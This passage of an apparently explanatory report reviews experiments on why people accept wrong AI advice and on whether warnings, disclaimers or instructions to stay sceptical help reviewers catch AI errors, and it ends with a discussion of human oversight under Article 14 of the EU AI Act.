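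If anchoring matters, people should resist wrong advice better when they make their own judgement first. The radiographers judged first, and the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was about 18 percentage points. For the doctors, who saw the advice from the start, the gap was about 40 points. This fits the anchoring explanation but doesn't prove it, because the tasks and the staff also differed.

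People may also follow advice they doubt because they have nothing to replace it with. In two experiments with 1,250 participants each, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), people read about a hit-and-run accident and watched a deepfake of a witness who accused a politician. A warning that the video was a deepfake made people think the politician less likely to be guilty, but they still thought guilt more likely than people who saw no video did. Even when people were also told that the supposed witness had fraud convictions, the video kept about half its influence.

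The researchers suggest that rejecting the accusation left people without an explanation of who drove the car, because the fake witness had named the only suspect. They could have tested this directly by giving some participants another suspect, but they didn't.

An earlier pair of experiments, with 1,223 participants, comes closer to testing this. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), people read a misleading ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. A passage about AI's biases and tendency to make things up lowered trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. The researchers suggest that readers didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments.

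In the second experiment, some people also read a correction after the article. The correction said that the article's evidence was largely incorrect and set out criticisms of the theory. The article no longer had a detectable influence on people who read both the passage and the correction. This fits the idea that people who doubt a claim need something to replace it. But the correction alone didn't work clearly better than the passage alone, so the advantage of supplying counterarguments is uncertain.

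Expertise can give people their own answer to compare with the AI's. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82 and 46 per cent, but still misjudged most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The radiologists may have had little reason to doubt the suggestions, because the first ten were all correct.

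People without an answer may take their own confusion as a sign that the AI is right. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, a summary by the French business school IÉSEG of three experiments by Domenico Di Prisco and Silvia Dello Russo, reports that people stopped trying to solve the problem when unexpected events upset their understanding of a situation. They assumed the AI was correct and tried to make sense of its suggestion. If they couldn't, they became more likely to accept it, even when it was absurd. When events went as expected, people tended to dismiss an AI that contradicted them.

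### When "I don't know" disappears

People decline to answer questions much less often when an AI offers an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues asked film questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, and let participants decline any of them. In their first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The drop was as steep when the advice appeared automatically, from 35 to 1 per cent.

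In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised people's average confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 when no money was at stake, even though they got fewer questions right. About half of the extra wrong answers replaced an "I don't know", and the rest replaced a right answer.

Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones restored only a little of their willingness to decline questions. With these incentives, people who were automatically shown AI advice declined 7 per cent of the questions, while people without AI declined 39 per cent.

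Marcoccia and colleagues didn't select people who distrusted AI, and participants' high confidence suggests that many had few doubts left once they saw an answer. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who keep doubting. They do show that lacking an answer, which ought to make people cautious, can make them easier to mislead.

### Trust in the AI and confidence in oneself

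Someone who thinks little of an AI may think even less of their own ability. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, describe a 1994 study by John Lee and Neville Moray in which people turned to automation only when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves. On this account, a reviewer who rates the AI 4 out of 10 and themselves 3 will use it, while a reviewer who rates the AI 7 and themselves 8 won't, so predictions based only on their stated trust in the AI would be wrong for both.

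Stated distrust may predict behaviour so weakly partly because reliance on AI also depends on people's confidence in themselves. If reliance depends only on the difference between trust and self-confidence, and the two vary equally and independently, trust can't correlate with reliance at more than about 0.71, even with perfect measurement. The limit is lower if people who trust AI also tend to be sure of themselves.

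Most of the evidence on self-confidence comes from people deciding whether to hand over a whole task, but Papantonis and Belle studied advice. They had 112 people predict, with a model's help, whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, and found that self-confidence affected how much people relied on the model. Loconte and colleagues had a similar result in a lie-detection experiment, where people who thought they were better judges than the detector moved further from its verdicts. In the study of nurses and doctors, more self-confident participants also rated wrong recommendations lower relative to right ones. However, this came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers didn't link it to which errors people accepted.

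The evidence that convenience matters is the least direct. The students' late-night questions suggest that convenience affects which source people turn to, and survey respondents gave lack of time as a reason for not checking at all. Neither finding shows that someone who has already found a mistake will approve it to save effort. The emissions experiment comes closer, because people rejected fewer readings when they had to enter the correct value for each one they rejected.

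### When following a doubted source is reasonable

Doubting a source and following it anyway is consistent if every alternative is worse. Suppose a person answering two-option questions is right 55 per cent of the time and knows that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, then when the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is:

(0.70 × 0.45) ÷ (0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.55) ≈ 66%

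A person who truthfully says that an AI is wrong in three cases out of ten should still follow its advice if they would make more mistakes on their own, even though they will accept some of its errors. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that following AI advice is usually rational when the advice is good.

In the experiments with money, participants lost as much for a wrong answer as they earned for a right one, and they could decline to answer at no cost. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if their chance of being right was above 50 per cent. Someone who thinks the AI's answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right should decline, unless they have a better answer of their own. Without the money, a wrong answer costs nothing, so even a poor guess is worth making.

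An emissions reviewer has less excuse for approving an AI reading they doubt, because they can check the table on the screen. But if their doubt is about a reporting rule they don't understand, the table won't settle it, and accepting the AI's reading may be their best guess.

It is reasonable for a reviewer to approve a doubtful reading when the AI is probably right, but doing so every time can be bad for the employer, who receives the AI's errors without hearing about the reviewer's doubts. Those doubts are useful because the doctors in the 2021 X-ray experiment were less confident in their diagnoses when they were wrong. An employer could collect them by adding an "unsure" button that sends the reading to a second person. But people rarely said "I don't know" once they had seen an AI's answer, so reviewers may not press the button often enough unless they record their own reading first.

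## Whether making people distrustful improves their checking

An employer could try to make existing reviewers more distrustful instead of hiring sceptics. This would help only if distrust itself leads people to catch errors. Surveys can't show that, because sceptics may also be more cautious people, and their caution could be what helps them catch errors. To test this, researchers have to make a randomly chosen group more distrustful and see whether it misses fewer errors than a comparison group.

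Some warnings about AI have reduced missed errors in experiments, and others haven't. Nobody has shown that the successful ones worked by making people more distrustful. People can also learn from a warning how often the AI is wrong, guess what the researchers want, or feel that it's acceptable to disagree with a machine.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether distrust helps, with 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, using a rule they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real photographs or AI-made. Everyone classified 216 images alone in a first session and 216 with a simulated AI's advice in a second. The three best performers earned a bonus (€40 in the laboratory).

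The AI was correct about 90 per cent of the time in the first third of the second session. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75, 60 and 45 per cent, and returned to 90 per cent for the last third.

All participants read that the AI had done very well in a test but could still make errors. The researchers told the comparison group to use its advice. They told the sceptical group that some errors would be obvious to a human and that intuition was a useful guide to the others. They also told this group to use the advice but stay cautious, and to decide for themselves when to rely on it.

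| | Sceptical group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Right advice rejected | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Images classified correctly | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Improvement in d′ over the first session | 0.85 | 0.89 |

In this experiment, d′ measures how well people told the two kinds of image apart, not how well they told right advice from wrong. Advice raised average d′ from 0.95 to 1.83. The sceptical group improved slightly less, but the margins of error overlap almost completely (0.78 to 0.93, against 0.82 to 0.95). According to the abstract, the instruction worsened performance. Peters describes the result better in a Paderborn University statement, saying the instruction had "hardly any impact on the use of advice".

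The small differences suggest that the sceptical group was slightly more willing to reject advice, whether it was right or wrong. Right advice helped them less, by 0.13 on the d′ scale, which was probably not due to chance. Wrong advice may also have hurt them less, by 0.07, but that could easily be chance. Only one of the four versions of the experiment (shapes in the laboratory) showed the expected benefit, and the researchers couldn't explain why the others didn't.

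The instruction also didn't clearly make people more distrustful. On seven-point scales, the sceptical group rated their trust 0.17 points lower and their distrust 0.16 points higher, and both differences could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a single instruction of this kind does little, but weak evidence about how real distrust would affect people's checking.

When people developed their own level of trust, those who reported more trust accepted more advice (a correlation of 0.37). They also gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice. Telling people to be sceptical made almost no difference when Peters and Scharlau tried it, though a researcher with only these correlations might have recommended it.

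The drop in the AI's accuracy changed people's ratings more than the instruction did. Trust fell and distrust rose once accuracy had dropped well below 75 per cent, and neither returned to its starting level when the AI recovered. (The abstract mistakenly reverses this, but the results and the university's statement both show that trust fell.) Yet people performed no better in the last third than in the first, with a d′ of about 2.0 in both. Greater distrust had not made them better at using the advice, although tiredness could have hidden a benefit. Every participant experienced the drop in accuracy, so there was no group without it for comparison.

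Peters and Scharlau expected at most a modest effect because people saw the instruction only before they started. They suggest that an on-screen reminder throughout the task might work better, and that distrust may help only people with enough expertise to recognise bad advice. Their figures support the point about expertise, because someone who can't tell whether a face is real has little basis for deciding which advice to reject. Participants classified about two-thirds of the images correctly on their own, while the AI was right on about 80 per cent.

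### Warnings in a simulated diagnosis task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave people a much easier task. Participants imagined they were doctors and looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. The majority colour showed whether the patient had an invented disease. A simulated AI advised on the first 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all with the same mixture of colours, such as 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

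In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80 per cent were correct. They told a third group nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people online, some participants read a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The others read only that such systems can help reduce human error.

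The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

| | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, general warning | 17% | 14% |
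| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people who learned about the AI's errors followed less of its wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice. On the equally difficult pictures that the AI got right, error rates were between 5 and 7 per cent in every group of the first experiment, and about 6 per cent with and without the warning in the second. So the warnings seem to have improved people's judgement of the advice, not just made them more likely to reject it.

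Vicente and Matute recommend telling people an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance. They also cite experiments by Kim and Song in which either wording made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that never had the AI. This time the warning made no clear difference while the AI was on. In the two experiments combined, the error rate was 24 per cent for people who read the warning and 32 per cent for people who didn't. That gap of 8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7, so the warning probably helps, but perhaps only slightly. The AI led to far more errors than the warning prevented, since the error rate for people without the AI was only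 4 per cent.

According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the warning in the third experiment did help people after the researchers switched the AI off. People who hadn't read it made clearly more errors than people who never had the AI, while people who had read it did not. But the difference in error rates between those who had read the warning (15 per cent) and those who hadn't (24 per cent) could be due to chance, so the warning may not have helped.

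Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes, with or without a warning. In the second experiment, 93 per cent of those who read the warning said they had noticed errors, compared with 82 per cent of the others. In the first experiment, the group given no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22 per cent, closer to the true 17 per cent than either other group. Yet this group also followed the most wrong advice. Its members had a fair idea of how often the AI was wrong but didn't use it when the advice was wrong.

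The general warning also didn't clearly lower trust. After the third experiment, people who had read the warning rated their trust in healthcare AI at 6.2 out of 9, compared with 6.3 for those who hadn't. In all three experiments, people who trusted healthcare AI more had followed more of the wrong advice (correlations of 0.35 to 0.42), but they rated their trust after the task, which may have affected their answers.

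### Why the experiments disagree

The findings of Peters and Scharlau differ less from those of Vicente and Matute than the two teams' conclusions suggest. Peters and Scharlau found almost no benefit, while Vicente and Matute found a clear benefit from a general warning in one experiment but not in its replication. Peters and Scharlau had only about 65 people in each group, so they could have missed a drop of several percentage points in the share of errors people accepted.

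The two experiments also had different comparison groups. Everyone in the image experiment read that the AI could make errors, and the sceptical group read a stronger warning. In the diagnosis task, the comparison group read only about the benefits of AI. Warning people about errors may have more effect if they haven't already been warned.

Whether people could act on their doubt probably matters more. Anyone who doubted a diagnosis could look at the picture again and see which colour was in the majority. The AI also failed on the same mixture of colours every time, so a wary person could learn when to ignore it. In the image experiment, the errors were random, and looking at a face again often didn't show whether the AI was right. Neither team varied the difficulty of its task, so this explanation is untested.

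### Lower trust with little change in behaviour

Spearing and colleagues had people read a passage about AI's flaws before a misleading article, which lowered trust by about 0.4 standard deviations in both experiments. Their statistics imply that the passage reduced the article's influence by about a tenth in the first experiment and three-tenths in the second, but both reductions could be due to chance.

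If the link between trust and reliance is entirely causal and as weak as it was among the dermatologists described earlier, lowering trust by 0.4 standard deviations would lower reliance by only about 0.1. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Spearing and colleagues had about 100. Their result suggests that a short text can't create enough distrust to change behaviour much, but it doesn't show that distrust has no effect.

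They also tried the sentence that ChatGPT shows its users, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Placed after the article, it had no clear effect on trust or on the article's influence.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the same warning on 186 medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses for three invented patients. The students then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. They changed it 15.9 per cent of the time with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it.

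This experiment can't show whether warnings help people catch errors, because the researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so there was no error to catch. It also can't rule out an effect on whether students take advice. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly reduce their trust further. If so, warnings will have the least effect on people who already distrust AI.

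A disclaimer reduced over-reliance on a language model's advice in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 people logic questions from a law school entrance test and pictures from which to estimate numbers. Participants answered alone, saw the model's advice, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some with the parts the model was unsure of highlighted, and some without the answer, which they had to work out from the advice. All three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally didn't improve people's ability to rely on the model when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice.

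One would expect that pattern if a general warning mainly lowers people's threshold. Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Promoting negative attitudes to AI did not reliably stop people from accepting its wrong advice either, according to work by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cited in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.

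### Warnings that say where the AI fails

A more specific warning can direct people's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong.

Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 emissions readings wrong, and eight of those errors are among the 20 Scope 3 readings. A reviewer has time to check only 20 readings and catches every error in the ones they check. If a warning tells the reviewer only that the AI makes mistakes, they may check 20 readings at random and will find two errors on average. If it tells them that the AI often misreads Scope 3 figures, they can check those 20 and find eight. They can do this without becoming more distrustful of AI in general.

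Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested such warnings on 225 people in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Each participant spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images, or identified birds. A third worked alone, a third had a simulated AI, and a third had the AI with warnings about its weak spots. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, but on only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. The warnings appeared beside the difficult items and gave details such as how often the AI confused two kinds of woodpecker.

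On the reviews and the birds, people with the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone. They were not more accurate on the satellite images, where people were already about 90 per cent accurate. Adding the warnings to the AI did not clearly raise overall accuracy on any task. The warnings clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six difficult groups of items, the woodpeckers, so Blanchard and colleagues overstate the result when they summarise it as better error-checking in all three areas.

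People could tell the two woodpecker species apart without the AI, but many accepted its wrong answer when it gave one. A specific warning brought their accuracy back up. With the hotel reviews, the warning told people that the AI was usually wrong about reviews with many exclamation marks, but they couldn't tell for themselves which were fake. Always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer on these reviews would have been right four times out of five. Evidently few people did this, since the warning didn't clearly improve their accuracy.

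Part of the improvement came from people following the AI more often on items without a warning, where it was right 95 per cent of the time. But a reviewer who reads that Scope 3 is the problem may stop checking the other figures, and would then miss the two errors among them.

The warnings didn't change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they would use it again. So if specific warnings do improve checking, they seem able to do so without making people distrustful. But each group had only about 25 people, so Cabrera and colleagues could have missed moderate changes in trust and moderate benefits on the other difficult items.

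### Awareness as a legal safeguard

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to the first high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, requires providers to make it possible for overseers to keep in mind that they may follow the system's output automatically or too readily. The experiments test this requirement only indirectly, because researchers told people that the AI could be wrong, whereas Article 14 concerns awareness of one's own tendency to follow it. Someone may know that an AI makes mistakes and still believe they would notice them. None of these experiments tested a warning such as "people often accept this system's wrong answers even when they could have found the right one themselves".

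Even so, the results give little reason to rely on awareness alone. More than four in five participants in the second and third diagnosis experiments said they had noticed the AI's errors. Yet in the third experiment, people who had read the warning still followed about a third of the wrong advice, while people without the AI did the same task almost perfectly.

Extensive training may not be enough to make people catch AI errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave some of them advice containing deliberate errors. Those doctors scored lower than the ones who got error-free advice. But every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

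Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations. A provider could meet this requirement by saying where the system tends to fail, which gives overseers more to act on than a reminder that AI is fallible. The information has to be accurate, because a warning can lead people to reject good output. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

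Pay and feedback improved people's judgement of a chatbot's advice more clearly than most of these warnings did, so an employer can combine them with a specific warning.

A provider can test its own warning by giving people outputs with planted errors, showing the warning to a random half of them, and counting both missed errors and false rejections. If the benefit is as large as in the combined diagnosis experiments, and people's error rates vary as much, the provider would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.
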